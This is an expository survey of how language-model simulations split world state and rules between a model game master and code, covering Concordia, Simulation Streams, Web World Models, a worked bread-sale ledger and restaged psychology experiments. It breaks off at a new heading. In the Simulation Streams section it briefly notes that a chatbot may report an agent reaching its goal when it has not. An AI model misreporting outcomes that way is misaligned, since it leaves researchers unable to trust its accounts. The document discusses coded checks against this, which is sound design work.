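# Explicit State and Code-Executed Rules in Language-Model Simulations

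## Game masters, world state and transition rules

A language-model simulation is one in which large language models, the programs behind chatbots, play the people in an invented setting such as a village, a market or a fishing community. Researchers use these simulations to model social behaviour and to test how AI systems act in groups, and game designers use them to run interactive stories. Each character, or agent, is usually a language model whose prompt describes who the character is and what has happened to it so far. The game master is the part of the program that stands in for the rest of the world. When an agent writes that it sells a neighbour three loaves, for example, the game master decides whether the sale goes through and who owns what afterwards.

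A game master can be another language model that reads what the agents intend and writes what happens next, or ordinary code that applies fixed rules to a table of possessions. Many designs combine the two, but they differ in which decisions they leave to the model and which to the code. This choice affects how the results can be interpreted. If prices in a simulated market collapse, the cause may be how the agents traded or an error in the game master's record of their money.

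### The simulation loop

*Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) describes the loop used by Concordia, Google DeepMind's library for building such simulations. Most of the field shares this loop in some form. An agent says in plain English what it intends to do, for example "Alex makes breakfast". The game master decides the outcome and writes an event statement, a sentence recording what happened. It then sends observations only to the agents who could have noticed the event. The observations enter those agents' memories, and the loop repeats.

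An action in this scheme is only an attempt, and the game master determines its result. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) relies on this separation when it uses Concordia to stage laboratory experiments with simulated participants. The participants describe their intentions in open-ended text, while the game master keeps the consequences within the experimental procedure.

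A compact notation helps from here on. Write *s* for the world state, meaning everything the simulation treats as true at a given moment, and *a* for the action. Then

s' = T(s, a) and o = O(s)

where T is the transition rule, which gives the next state s', and O is the observation function, which turns a state into what an agent perceives. After each step the game master applies O to the new state. Since Bob should not see into Alice's purse, each agent normally has its own version of O. If several agents act at once, *a* stands for all their actions together, and T must also settle conflicts, such as two customers reaching for the last loaf. Where chance plays a part, T returns a set of possible next states with probabilities. A language model acting as game master usually falls under that heading, because it samples its text and may rule differently on the same action twice.

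In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) split each transition into the direct effect of an action and the changes the environment then makes by itself. Turning on a tap directly changes the sink from off to on, and the environment then fills the cup under it with water. Fish breeding overnight and bread going stale are also environmental changes, and a game master that considers only what the agents said will miss them.

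The state can also change without the change showing in the observations. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen et al., 2026) gives the example of deleting a file on a computer. The command may print nothing informative, yet a later attempt to open the file should produce an error. Rereading old observations may not reveal the change, so the simulator has to work it out when it happens and keep track of it.

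*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text-based world models, distinguishes between representing the state *s* as free-form language, structured records or executable code. A structured record is close to what engineers call typed state, which a program keeps as named variables, each with a declared kind of value, such as a whole number of coins or a location from a fixed list. The survey also separates systems that produce the whole next state from systems that produce only a state change, or delta, which lists the edits and leaves everything else unchanged.

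In a fully coded world, the transition function T and the observation function O are code that anyone can read. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) describes game programs with separate functions that return the state after an action, the legal actions, and what each player can observe. In a simulation that runs entirely in prose, the model has to work out all three as it writes the next paragraph.

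### A sale of bread

Suppose a village has two inhabitants. Alice has 10 loaves and 4 coins. Bob has no loaves and 20 coins. Alice sells Bob 3 loaves for 6 coins.

The correct state change has four edits: Alice loses 3 loaves and gains 6 coins, and Bob gains 3 loaves and loses 6 coins. A language model narrating the sale instead might write that Alice wraps three loaves for Bob, that her purse now holds ten coins, and that Bob walks home pleased with his bread and the twenty coins in his pocket. This reads well, but it adds the six coins to Alice's purse without subtracting them from Bob's money.

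| | Alice's loaves | Alice's coins | Bob's loaves | Bob's coins | All loaves | All coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | 10 | 4 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 24 |
| Correct result | 7 | 10 | 3 | 14 | 10 | 24 |
| Faulty prose account | 7 | 10 | 3 | 20 | 10 | 30 |

Six coins have appeared without a source, increasing the village's money supply by a quarter. If the text is the only record, the next step starts from it, and Bob can buy bread he should not be able to afford. *Simulation Streams* (Sunehag and Leibo, 2025) lists this kind of mistake among the weaknesses of simulations that consist only of prompting a chatbot: the model can fail to track what is in an inventory, and such inconsistencies compound over a very long run. The example only illustrates the mistake and shows that the prose may contain no sign of it. How often current models make it is a separate, empirical question.

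Three terms describe what went wrong and what else could have gone wrong. An invariant is a statement, such as "nobody has fewer than zero coins", that holds in the starting state and in every state the rules can reach. Conservation is the invariant that a total changes only through declared sources and sinks. The village should therefore still have 24 coins after the sale. The number of loaves may rise when Alice bakes and fall when Bob eats, if the rules name baking as a source and eating as a sink. Legality means that an action takes effect only when its stated preconditions hold. For the sale, Alice must have at least 3 loaves and Bob at least 6 coins. In Concordia, money can be a grounded variable, the library's name for a quantity that code tracks, and Vezhnevets and colleagues suggest that the game master might stop agents from paying more than they have.

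These properties are independent. If Bob could pay 25 coins, Alice would hold 29 and Bob minus 5, so the sale would be illegal but the total would still be 24. In the faulty account, every precondition held but the total is wrong. A game master that moved 5 coins when the agreed price was 6 would pass both tests and still get the sale wrong. A programmer can sometimes prove that coded rules always preserve an invariant, but the proof is only as useful as the choice of invariant. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 400 works, sorts world models by the constraints that a legitimate transition must satisfy. The sorting is meant to show which invariants a method tries to preserve and which questions it can answer reliably.

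### Four jobs

The game master does four jobs between Alice's words and Bob's next observation, and either a language model or code can do each one.

1. Interpret the action. "Bob can have three of these for six" has to become a sale of 3 loaves, from Alice to Bob, for 6 coins in total.
2. Compute the effect, here the four edits.
3. Store the result, so that the next step starts from it.
4. Narrate it to the agents.

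Each job can fail while the others succeed. A game master might misread the price as six coins per loaf and then correctly calculate a total of 18. It might compute the right balances but lose them some steps later, when the passage that mentioned them drops out of the model's context. Or the database might correctly list Bob's balance as 14 coins while the game master tells him he has 20, so Bob will plan his next purchase around money he does not have.

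*World-State Transformations for Neuro-symbolic Interactive Storytelling* (Góngora, Chiruzzo and colleagues, 2026), a small study, reports a failure of interpretation. In its game, the player looks for a pet turtle that the main character calls Hojita, and many players used that name. The language model sometimes proposed moving an object called "Hojita". The code had no object with that name, so it rejected the move. The stored world stayed consistent, but the player's sensible action had no effect.

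Separating the jobs also makes it easier to see what a hybrid system delegates. Clerc, Lourdeaux and colleagues (2026), in *Creating Hybrid Interactive Narrative Systems with LLM*, built a platform for interactive stories and tried it on Little Red Riding Hood. It stores the world as a set of facts. The player types anything at all, and the platform treats the input as a proposal. A language model matches the proposal to an operation with three parts: preconditions (Pre), facts to add (Add) and facts to delete (Del). If every precondition is among the current facts, code computes

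s' = (s \ Del) ∪ Add

which means the old facts, without the deleted ones, together with the added ones. If a precondition fails, the platform rejects the action and leaves the state as it was. The player then gets a textual description of whatever is perceptible.

The model interprets the player's words and code computes the result, but the model sometimes writes the rules that the code executes. When no existing operation matches the player's words, the model writes a new one, including its preconditions and effects. Code then applies that operation exactly, including any mistakes. If the model wrote a sale that pays Alice and charges nobody, for example, the code would still add the money to Alice's balance. An account of how results are computed should therefore cover who wrote each rule as well as what executes it.

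In *Orchestrated Reality*, Huang, Li and Fang (2026) complain that nearly all existing language-model games use a single prompt to make the model describe the surroundings, speak for every character and apply the rules, so whatever the narrator asserts becomes true. They attribute this to the games' architecture, not to language models themselves. Their system still gets the narration and the proposed state change from a single model call, but code checks the state change before storing it.

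### From tabletop games to AI Dungeon

The game master comes from tabletop role-playing games such as Dungeons & Dragons, where one participant describes an invented world and rules on what the others try to do. No rulebook can cover every action, so human game masters weigh what a player intends and how it would affect the fictional world in that situation, as Góngora and colleagues explain. Dice and written scores, such as health points, determine a few things that nobody may improvise. Text adventures of the 1970s moved the whole task into code. In Colossal Cave Adventure (1976), players typed commands of one or two words, and the program described where they were and what their actions had done. Zork also used a parser to recognise each command and trigger an update that the designers had programmed for that action. Meanwhile, social and natural scientists had been building agent-based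 models, in which many simple coded agents interact under explicit rules. NetLogo is a well-known platform for these models, which Sunehag and Leibo describe as brittle when something happens that the rules do not cover.

AI Dungeon replaced the coded rules of a text adventure with a language model. Nick Walton, a student at Brigham Young University, released the first version in April 2019 after games of Dungeons & Dragons with his brothers made him wonder whether a computcould run one. According to Aaron Reed's history *2019: A.I. Dungeon*, a later version let players type any command, and GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, continued the story. The game had no parser or simulated world, so nothing kept track of characters, places or belongings. To compensate, Walton's company gave the model the last eight exchanges and any facts the player had pinned. It also trained a separate model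 to detect sentences announcing that the player had completed a quest. Reed observes that a programmer could easily add an inventory to a parser game, but that teaching AI Dungeon the concept was almost impossible. The game drew 100,000 players within a week of its relaunch in December 2019. Harris (2020), reviewing it a month later in *Creating the ever-improvising text adventures of AI Dungeon 2*, noted that it occasionally lost track of the situation over several turns.

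A simulation without stored state also leaves little to inspect afterwards. *Analysing the Narrative Paradox through Formal Models and Properties in Interactive Narrative* (Clerc, Sallak and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures for comparing interactive stories but excludes systems like AI Dungeon, because an analyst would first have to reconstruct a world state from the generated text. An economist would have to do the same to count the coins in a village simulated only in prose.

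### Four views on dividing the work

Zork and AI Dungeon are the two ends of the range, and since 2023 designers have argued for four ways of combining language and code. The first is to let a language model decide outcomes in prose by default and add code for the features a designer knows how to program. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes this mixture for the current Concordia. The second is stricter. In Sunehag and Leibo's Simulation Streams, typed variables hold the state, coded formulas enforce the rules of the world, and the model fills in steps such as an agent's plans and choices. In the third, which Huang and colleagues favor, the model proposes each state change and a code validator accepts or rejects it. In the fourth, the model writes the rules themselves as a program, which then runs the world.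 *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) applies this approach to an agent learning about its surroundings, and *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) applies it to board and card games.

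## The case for letting the game master decide in prose

The first of the four views is that a language model should decide the outcome of every action unless the designer has a particular reason to use code. The usual reason is that a study depends on a quantity, such as votes in an election or money in a market, and an error in it would spoil the result. Concordia has followed this approach since its first release in 2023, and its designers have argued for it at length.

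### One turn in the 2023 design

In the original Concordia, the game master keeps the world state partly in a searchable memory of English sentences and partly in grounded variables. Each of its components is a small module that tracks one aspect of the world, such as where everybody is, and describes it in a sentence. According to Vezhnevets and colleagues, the game master must repeatedly determine the state of the world, what event follows from an agent's attempted action, what the agents observe of that event, and how it affects the grounded variables.

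Agents take their turns in a random order. The table shows the calls that the 2023 code makes during one turn, using the bread sale from the previous section as the example.

| Step | In the bread sale | Code or model |
|---|---|---|
| Refresh the components and brief the agent | Alice learns that she is at the market with 10 loaves and 4 coins | Code makes the calls and limits what Alice sees; a component may ask the model to update its summary |
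| Ask the agent to act | "Alice offers Bob three loaves for six coins" | Alice's language model |
| Show the attempt to the components | The components receive the offer before any ruling on it | Code passes the text on |
| Write the event statement | "Bob accepts, and Alice hands him three loaves for six coins" | Code joins the components' sentences into a prompt; the model reasons step by step and writes the ruling |
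| Update the components | Alice now has 7 loaves and 10 coins, Bob 3 loaves and 14 coins | The model or coded logic works out the change; Python stores the numbers |
| Inform other agents | Bob observes the sale | The model or coded logic decides who noticed |
| Check for the end | The episode continues | Code asks each component whether to stop |

In the notation of the 2023 paper, slightly simplified, the event statement *e* comes from

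e ~ p(· | f(z), a)

where *z* is the set of sentences from the components, *f* arranges them into a prompt, *a* is the attempted action and *p* is the language model. The ~ sign stands for sampling. The transition rule T from the previous section has become two steps with a sentence between them. First the model writes what happened, and then the components work out from that sentence what changed. If the sentence mentions only that Bob paid for the bread, the component that tracks money has to find the price elsewhere or guess it.

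### What Python does for a grounded variable

Vezhnevets and colleagues write that Python tracks the grounded variables, but that does not guarantee correct arithmetic. For each variable, a specialised component stores the value, updates it after relevant events, and phrases it as a sentence for the game master's next prompt. The component needs no judgement to store the number 14 or print "Bob has 14 coins", but it does need judgement to update the number if all it has is a sentence about a sale.

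In Concordia's inventory component, a model reasons about who gained and lost what, and Python records the answer. *Recent Releases of gdm-concordia* (2025), Ecosyste.ms' copy of the project's release notes, lists an improved prompt for inventory calculation in June 2024 and added context for the component's chain of thought in September 2024. Of the four jobs in the previous section, code now handles storage, while the model still computes the effect. The program can no longer lose Bob's balance, but if the model fails to charge him, Python stores the wrong total.

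The September 2024 release also added a switch, off by default, that stops the inventory component from increasing the amount of any item. Applied literally, the switch would also block the sale of bread, because Bob's number of loaves has to increase from 0 to 3. It therefore seems best suited to settings where people only use things up.

A designer who needs exact trades can write the update in code, as Simulation Streams does for the rules of its worlds. Concordia's components can contain any ordinary program, including differential equations, as long as they can output their state in words. Concordia 2.1, released in August 2025, added a marketplace component that handles the logic for trades of goods between buyers and sellers.

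The maintainers have also moved some of the narration into code. Version 2.1 replaced certain model calls with simple string editing in the components that write observations and deliver events. According to Google DeepMind's *Releases* (2026), a later version lets designers turn off model-written observations to prevent information from leaking. For example, a model that writes Bob's view of the sale from a prompt containing everyone's balances might mention Alice's balance.

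Code can also corrupt a prose record. Until a fix in February 2026, Concordia's memory could discard an action as a duplicate if the agent had used identical words in an earlier round, and the game master then ruled on stale data. For example, if Alice made the same offer two days in a row, the second offer could have been lost.

Some software uses the term "grounded variable" more loosely. The United Nations University offers a form-based builder for Concordia simulations that tracks quantities such as morale, budget and health. It can use a language model to extract a variable's history from the logs after the simulation has finished. Such a history may describe the run well, but it can't prevent overspending during the run. When a study reports grounded variables, it therefore matters whether the values constrained events or only summarised them.

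### The game master as a configurable entity

In the 2023 version, the game master was a special kind of object that also ran the simulation loop. Version 2.0, released in July 2025, made the game master an entity like the agents. An entity is a named container whose behaviour comes entirely from the components a designer puts into it. It can represent a person, a company with accounts, or a court with proceedings.

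The program's two main calls to an entity are *observe*, which delivers information, and *act*, which requests an action. On an *act* call, many context components supply information such as memories, goals or a table of possessions. A single acting component then combines this information and returns one action. For a game master, that action can be a ruling on what an agent has tried to do.

A designer can replace one part of the world without rewriting the rest. If money disappears from a model-run market, the designer can swap in a coded marketplace and leave the model to handle gossip and quarrels. In the 2025 paper, Vezhnevets and colleagues describe engineers writing and testing components, and designers assembling them, often without writing component code. The designer also chooses how tightly to constrain the game master. *Google DeepMind Releases Concordia Library v2.0* (Vezhnevets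 and Leibo, 2025) presents this mixing and matching as the new version's main attraction.

In Google DeepMind's *Concordia* library, the loop moved into a separate part called the engine. A sequential engine has entities take turns, which suits conversation. A simultaneous engine collects everyone's actions for the same step, as when traders all submit orders to a market. An asynchronous engine lets entities act at any time, as people do on social media. The 2025 paper describes all three, but version 2.0 of the library contained only the first two. The asynchronous engine arrived in March 2026 with version 2.4, which is still the latest version on the library's package page.

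The choice of engine changes what the game master must decide. If two customers want the last loaf, a sequential engine lets one buy it before the other asks. With a simultaneous engine, both requests arrive in the same step and the game master must choose between them. With the asynchronous engine, two actions may touch the same record at once, and according to the release notes, the game master is responsible for handling this safely. The 2023 library had an option to run turns concurrently, which was much faster, but its designers warned that it often produced inconsistencies and later removed it.

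### Evaluationists, Dramatists and Simulationists

How much of this a designer should code depends on the simulation's purpose. Vezhnevets and colleagues distinguish three kinds of user, adapting a typology from *System Does Matter*, a 2004 essay by the game designer Ron Edwards about what people want from tabletop role-playing. They do not prescribe an amount of code for each kind of user, but the users' priorities suggest one.

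The Evaluationist wants to find out which AI systems perform better, and needs balanced starting conditions, clear measures of success and reproducible results. If the game master rules more generously for one system than for another, the comparison is unfair. This user has the most to gain from coded scoring. Concordia has included a class that computes payoffs in coordination games since September 2024, and agents competed in a public contest on the platform that year.

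The Dramatist wants a good story, and Vezhnevets and colleagues expect such a user to put narrative satisfaction ahead of procedural consistency. The game master can work like a director, for example by telling the villain but not the hero about events planned for the third act. The Dramatist needs little code, because a rule applied consistently can still spoil the story, as when a coded hunger rule kills the hero in the second scene.

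The Simulationist wants to learn about real social or physical processes, in what Edwards calls a "little pocket universe without fudging". Even for this user, Vezhnevets and colleagues recommend coding only the mechanisms under study and leaving the rest to the model. A study of inflation would then need an exact ledger, but a study of how rumours spread might need hardly any code.

The 2025 paper accepts that improving a scenario for one of the three users will make it worse for another. Research on AI safety often fits more than one category, because it compares models and makes claims about how institutions behave. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026), Concordia agents play government bodies such as a treasury or a parliament, and the researchers look for corruption. To keep the game master neutral, they gave it no preferred outcomes and did not let it introduce corrupt events. Its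 only structural intervention is a consent check that stops one agent from forcing another to act. A separate language model then scores the transcripts against a rubric. The neutral prompt removes an obvious source of bias, but the game master's assumptions about what a treasury can get away with may still affect whether a corrupt scheme succeeds.

### What classical models had to leave out

The strongest argument for prose is that it can include things older models could not. Builders of classical agent-based models had to write down every rule, so they often reduced people to simple reward maximisers and their surroundings to a few variables. Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that this limited which phenomena anyone could study. For example, models rarely combined findings about how people make decisions with findings about institutions, although both matter to how a community governs a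 shared resource. Game theory requires the modeller to know or assume even more in advance, including how everyone's actions combine into payoffs.

A lobster fishery, one of the applications suggested in the 2023 paper, illustrates the problem. A designer can code the lobster stock and the fishers' money fairly easily. But the fishers might also shame a neighbour who takes too much, cut his lines, bribe the harbour master or ask a priest to mediate. A classical model needs a rule for each of these, including how much reputation a fisher loses for cutting a line. A generative game master can draw on what its language model has learned about such conflicts. This frees the designer, in the words of the 2025 paper, "to code only the specific environmental mechanics critical to their research question".

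Concordia can also vary the level of detail. In a fishing village whose clock normally advances an hour at a time, a component can detect that somebody has gone fishing and start a second game master that simulates the trip in shorter time steps, then returns the resulting memories to the first. The 2023 library treats phones in a similar way. A nested game master translates "Alice schedules a meeting with Bob" into a call to a calendar app's function. The designer can implement that function with a prose description, a simple coded imitation, a language model playing the app, or the real service.

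Vezhnevets and colleagues advise modellers to make as few choices as possible, and to make them as general as possible, because complicated models tend to be brittle. This advice also favours letting the game master decide in prose, because every coded rule is one more choice that could be wrong.

This second argument is weaker than the first because a language model's rulings depend on unlisted assumptions about how shame or bribery works. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, points out that a generative game master's account of an action is still an interpretation of its consequences. If the model tends to predict that public shaming works, the simulated fishery will seem to govern itself, and the code will not show why. The 2023 paper acknowledges the related problems that language models can reproduce stereotypes and that their answers often depend on the exact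 wording of a prompt. It recommends varying the wording and incidental details to see whether the results hold. This can expose a ruling that depends on those details, but not a bias that persists however the prompt is worded.

Designers also have to know beforehand which mechanics are critical. Bribery may look like social background until an agent pays a bribe and the ledger has to change by the right amount. A boundary between code and prose that seemed sensible at the start can fail when agents do the kind of interesting thing that prose was supposed to allow.

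Saving programming effort is probably a minor reason to let the game master decide in prose. By UNU's count, standard Concordia examples with two to four agents and ready-made parts take 1,100 to 1,300 lines of Python, and examples with custom game masters and payoff logic reach 1,600. Custom rules therefore seem to add a few hundred lines to a program that is mostly set-up, and writing them is easier than foreseeing what they should cover.

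### Psychology experiments staged in scenes

The experiments in *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* suit a prose game master because they involve few quantities that must be kept consistent. The researchers restaged three classic psychology studies in Concordia, using the small Google model Gemma 2 for every model call. In one, a participant spends half an hour turning pegs on a board, and the experimenter then offers them $5 or $200 to tell the next participant that the task was enjoyable. In the 1959 original, people who received the smaller sum afterwards rated the task more highly. According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, they felt uncomfortable about having lied for too little money, and relieved that discomfort by deciding that the task was not so bad.

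The simulation divides the session into scenes, each with a location, a cast and scripted events. The script fixes the request, the payment and the participant's consent, which it inserts into the agent's memory as a past event. The game master decides in prose what happens between the scripted events, in two-minute steps, and also plays Bob, the next participant. The main measurement is the agent's answer to a survey question, a rating from −5 to +5, and the agent keeps no memory of the question. The rating does not depend on the game master's bookkeeping, so errors like those in the bread sale cannot distort it.

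The researchers built agents around three theories of attitude change and ran each condition 50 times. All three kinds of agent rated the task more highly for $5 than for $200. The dissonance agent's ratings averaged 0.92 and 0.09, compared with 1.35 and −0.05 in the original study. An agent with no built-in theory averaged 1.15 and 1.33, so it did not show the effect. In another experiment, the agents learned that they had to eat a dead earthworm, then unexpectedly got the chance to measure it instead. Between 60% and 86% of the theory-driven agents ate it anyway, compared with 80% of the original participants and none of the agents without a theory. These matches are weak evidence about people, because the researchers kept adjusting the agents and scenes until the known effects appeared. They present the results as showing that the mechanisms are sufficient to produce the effects.

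Early agents treated turning the pegs as meditation and did not find it boring. Faced with the worm, they raised animal welfare and research ethics, and one complained that the study broke review board rules. The researchers responded mostly by adding more prose. For example, they gave agents a memory of finding the pegs tedious and, in a study of consumer products, a memory of having no ethical concerns about taking part.

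The product study also needed a numerical rule. Participants rate several items, choose one of two to take home, and then rate them all again. The choice should be hard for some participants and easy for others, but at first the framework could not make a later scene depend on earlier ratings. The researchers tried labeling items as desirable or undesirable in advance, but agents kept picking the supposedly undesirable ones, often because they distrusted consumer technology. The final design compares each agent's ratings. A hard choice is between items rated at most 1 point apart on an 8-point scale, and an easy choice is between items at least 3 points apart. Even then, the experimenter had to explain that "desirability" meant net usefulness, so that agents would not rate the products on political grounds.

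## The case for keeping state and rules in code

Designers who hold the second view use code by default to store the whole world state and execute every rule that anyone can write down. The language model supplies choices, dialogue and description. In the bread sale, a model playing Alice would decide whether to sell and what to say to Bob, and a formula would move the coins.

### Facts that exist before anyone asks

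One argument for keeping state in code is that a prose simulation leaves some facts undecided. Bicking (2025), a programmer reviewing the storytelling game Hidden Door, imagines a player who finds a suspicious treasure chest and can either open it or inspect it for traps. If the game stores nothing about the chest, inspecting it may reveal a trap that would not have been there had the player simply opened it, so the player's choice can determine whether the trap exists.

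This differs from the error in the bread sale because no sentence in the story contradicts another. It would still spoil an experiment, because the researcher cannot measure whether caution helps if a cautious agent's search can create the danger.

Bicking, writing about Intra, a text adventure with language-model characters, wants code to record who holds the key, which door is locked and which room the player is in. Moods and reputations can stay in words such as "growingly suspicious". A program can also store a fact without a coded rule for changing it. In Intra, the code records that a door is locked, but the rule for unlocking it is an instruction in the model's prompt. If the model judges that the player has tried to unlock the door, it adds a tag to its reply, and the code removes the restriction. Under the strict form of the second view, the test for unlocking would be in code too.

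### Simulation Streams

In January 2025, Google DeepMind released Simulation Streams, a small programming language for this kind of world. Joel Leibo, one of its two designers, also co-wrote the 2025 Concordia paper, which describes a game master that is "not a hardcoded computer game". Simulation Streams and Concordia differ mainly in what they leave to the model by default.

Besides lost inventories, Sunehag and Leibo list several faults of simulations that consist only of a chatbot prompt. The chatbot may cover several rounds in one sentence. It normally reads everything written so far, so a designer cannot easily keep a secret from one character. It may also write that an agent has reached its goal when the agent has not.

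Their formal definition of a simulation stream is a tuple of four parts:

S = (X, O, L, T)

X is the state space, the set of all states the world could be in. O is a set of operators, which change the state. L is the function that samples text from the language model, and T is a set of conditions for ending the run. (O and T therefore have different meanings here from those in the first section.) Each state is a list of variables, and each variable holds a number, a category such as true or false, or a piece of text. The state changes according to

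xₜ₊₁ = F(xₜ, oₜ, lₜ)

where oₜ is the operator that runs at step t and lₜ is whatever text the model contributes. An operator assigns a value to one main variable, so a single round of simulated time takes many of these steps. Each step also adds a row such as "move_x = 1" to an output stream, and the model reads parts of that stream as its context.

Apart from a name and some optional tags, an operator has four fields:

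- The formula is a Python expression that gives the variable its new value.
- The model condition is a true-or-false test. When it is false, code evaluates the formula as the designer wrote it. When it is true, the model writes the right-hand side of the assignment.
- The context query selects the earlier rows that the model may read, using their tags.
- The next field names the operator that runs afterwards.

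The context query serves as an observation function. To hide Alice's balance from Bob, the designer leaves the row with her balance out of the query for Bob's operators. The model also has a narrow task, which is to add one row to a repetitive pattern. If its reply does not fit the format, the framework samples another.

### Searching for cheese

Sunehag and Leibo explain the language with a program in which an agent looks for cheese on a 5 by 5 grid. In the first round, formulas set every row, including the agent's plans, so the model has an example to imitate. From the second round on, the model writes five of the rows. The table follows their sample output for the second round, which the agent starts at column 1, row 0.

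| Row | Value in round 2 | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| time | 2 | Formula: add 1 |
| high_level_plan | "Continue exploration" | Model |
| movement_plan | "Move downwards" | Model |
| move_x | 0 | Model |
| move_y | 1 | Model |
| location_x | 1 | Formula, from the old location and move_x |
| location_y | 1 | Formula, from the old location and move_y |
| previously_searched | (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) | Formula: add the new location |
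| cheese_found | False | Formula: look up the cell in a stored map |
| summary | Location, cells searched, "3 of 25 cells" covered | Model |

Another operator specifies the objective, which is also fixed. The model never sets cheese_found, so an agent cannot succeed by claiming to have found the cheese. The map does not appear in the output stream, and the model receives only what the lookup returns for the current cell.

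The location update is

location_x = max(0, min(4, location_x + move_x))

The columns run from 0 to 4. If the agent is in column 4 and the model writes a move of 1 to the right, the sum is 5, the min function reduces it to 4, and the agent stays where it is. Programmers call this clamping. This works for a position on a grid, but it can break conservation if a program clamps what one party pays without changing what the other receives.

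The location formula enforces only the rules written into it. The sample moves suggest that agents move one cell at a time, but the formula doesn't limit the distance. If an agent is in column 1 and the model writes a move of 3, the agent lands in column 4 in a single turn, skipping two cells. A designer who wants a one-cell limit has to add it to the code.

The model-written summary is another weak point. The model counts the cells itself, and the operator for the high-level plan can read that count in the next round. A wrong count would not change the stored state, but it would still send the agent searching in the wrong place.

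### Catch and an eight-market economy

In the first of two larger tests, three characters, Alice, Bob and Charlie, play catch in a park for 25 steps. The model produces each character's words and actions in a separate stream, and another entity adds incidents such as a passing ice cream truck. The program checks each reply against the state of the game. A character who tries to throw a ball that somebody else is holding gets one chance to revise the reply. Each character starts with 5 points and loses one if the revision is also inconsistent.

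Sunehag and Leibo ran the game ten times with each of five Gemini models. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash gave no inconsistent replies in 750 decisions, 250 for each character. The "thinking" version of the same model made a few mistakes. Gemini 1.0 Pro and 1.5 Pro made occasional mistakes, and Gemini 1.5 Flash made them much more often.

If the decisions were independent, a perfect score over 750 of them is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.4%. The test also does not show how much the framework helped, because it compares models inside Simulation Streams and has no group of games run from an ordinary chatbot prompt. The models are several generations old, so their ranking is weak evidence of what a current model would do.

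The second test is a market economy with housing, houses, bread, wood, grain, milk, fish and labour. Producers and consumers each have their own stream of experience, and formulas copy the current prices and inventories into it. A market maker sees the demand and inventory for each good before setting its price. In the plots, supply, demand and inventories rise and fall in cycles over 250 steps. Sunehag and Leibo consider this reasonable market behaviour, but they don't compare it with real market data. The test does show that a model-driven economy with a coded state can run for 250 steps without stalling or losing its format.

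Odd rules are easier to spot when they are written down, as one of the economy's formulas shows. Utility, the measure of how well off people are, equals 0.2 × (10 − labour inventory) when the inventory exceeds 5, and 0 otherwise. The paper describes this as representing leisure. As printed, utility jumps from 0 to 0.8 when the inventory goes from 5 to 6, then falls back to 0 at 10. That is an odd way to value free time, and it may be a mistake, but a reader can find it in one line and question it. If a prose game master treated leisure just as oddly, a reader would have to infer that from many rulings.

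Sunehag and Leibo also ran six small tasks from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards. One task was to find a key before opening a chest. Each run lasted 25 steps. The hand-written first round can contain part of the answer, so a good score can reflect the designer's hint as well as the model's planning. In another task, for example, a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to build up enough speed to leave a valley, and the initial plan may already contain that idea.

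Sunehag and Leibo released a configuration that takes its environment from an ordinary Python file, so designers of larger worlds don't have to write everything as one-line formulas.

### Web World Models

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Web World Models*, apply the same division to software that web developers already use. Ordinary web code and database schemas define what exists in the world and what can happen to it. A language model then generates text on top. They call the coded part physics, although it includes inventories and money, and the generated part imagination. With *p* for the first and *i* for the second, a step is

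p' = f(p, a), then i' ~ π(· | p')

where *f* is code, *a* is the action and *π* is the language model. Code first works out whether the door opens or the payment goes through, and the model then describes the result. The 2023 version of Concordia has the reverse order, with the sentence first and the numbers second.

One of the seven demonstrations, the Galaxy Travel Atlas, is a browser-based universe with no fixed edge. A program lays out galaxies, the lanes between stars, and clusters of planets, and gives each planet an identifier, a physical type and a risk profile. When the user clicks a planet, the model receives this record and writes a mission brief with entries for terrain, sky, signals and hazards. Velis Minor Node, for example, has a "stormglass" biome with crystalline hazards, and Threx Drift Node is a city built in a scrapyard. The model must return its text in named fields that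 match a declared type, so the page can always display it. If the model is unavailable, the program fills the page from templates.

This check applies only to the form of the answer. It catches a brief with no hazard entry, but a text field can still contain a false sentence, such as a description of a safe landing site that contradicts the planet's record. Feng and colleagues conclude that their approach leads to "hallucination-free worlds", but a type check can't guarantee that.

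The Atlas keeps a planet the same between visits by passing the planet's coordinates to a hash function, which always turns the same input into the same number. That number is the seed for the planet's layout, so code can rebuild the planet exactly without storing it. Feng and colleagues say the seed also fixes the randomness in the model's sampling, so that the text comes out the same each time.

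The second claim is doubtful. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025) reports sending one prompt to a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0, where the model always picks the likeliest next token (a word or word fragment) and a seed has no effect. The runs produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The texts differed because the load on the server changes how many requests the machine processes together, which changes the order in which it adds numbers and therefore how it rounds them. With specially written routines, all 1,000 texts were identical, but generation was slower.

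The Atlas has a more reliable safeguard, since it also saves generated text in files under the planet's seed and can show the same brief on a second visit. The layout can be reproduced without being stored.

Hashing also works only for places that visitors cannot change. If a player builds a mine on a planet, the coordinates still produce the untouched planet, so the program has to store the mine separately. A village economy consists mostly of such changes. Bob's 14 coins depend on what he bought, so the program cannot compute his balance from his address.

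Two other demonstrations let the model add to the rules. In AI Spire, a card game, a player can wish for a card that burns and freezes an enemy, and the model translates the wish into effect codes the game engine already supports. In AI Alchemy, when two substances meet for the first time, the model decides what they produce, such as ash from life and fire. The program saves that reaction and applies it from then on. So the second view allows a model to write a rule occasionally, as long as code executes it the same way every time.

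Feng and colleagues support their case with working demonstrations but no measurements. The Decoder's *Web world models could give AI agents consistent environments to explore* adds that the demonstrations are fairly simple and don't show whether the approach works when many agents act at once.

### Many agents in one coded world

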